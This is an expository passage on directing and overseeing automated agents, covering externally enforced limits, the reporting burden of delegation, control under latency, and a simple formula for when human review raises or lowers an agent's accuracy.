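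A limit given only as an instruction works only if the agent follows it. Software outside the agent can enforce some limits regardless of what the agent does, as with the policies Klein and colleagues described.

### What direction costs

Every way of directing a machine takes effort, and too much effort defeats the purpose of having the machine. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save people any mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. He proposes that delegating a task should determine what the machine reports. For example, a nurse who has asked a robot to deliver medicines by noon needs to know if it will be late, but not which lift it took.

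Directing a machine also adds delay. In the robotics challenge, Johnson and colleagues left the robot's balance entirely to its software, because an operator working with a half-second delay could do little to stop a fall. The operator did have plenty of time to check the robot's grip on a hose. Designers can therefore leave fast adjustments to the machine and give people control over slower decisions.

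People can also make a good action worse. Suppose an agent takes the right action in a share *r* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but spoils a share *s* of its correct actions. The share of right actions after review is:

*r − r × s + (1 − r) × c*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an agent's mistakes and spoils 3% of its correct actions. Her review raises the accuracy of an agent that is right 80% of the time to 87.6%, but slightly lowers the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time, to 94.65%, because the second agent leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more correct actions to spoil.

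The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If one of the agent's mistakes would send passwords to an outside company, preventing it may be worth spoiling several harmless actions. Reviewing only high-stakes requests also gives her fewer chances to spoil good actions and more time for each request.
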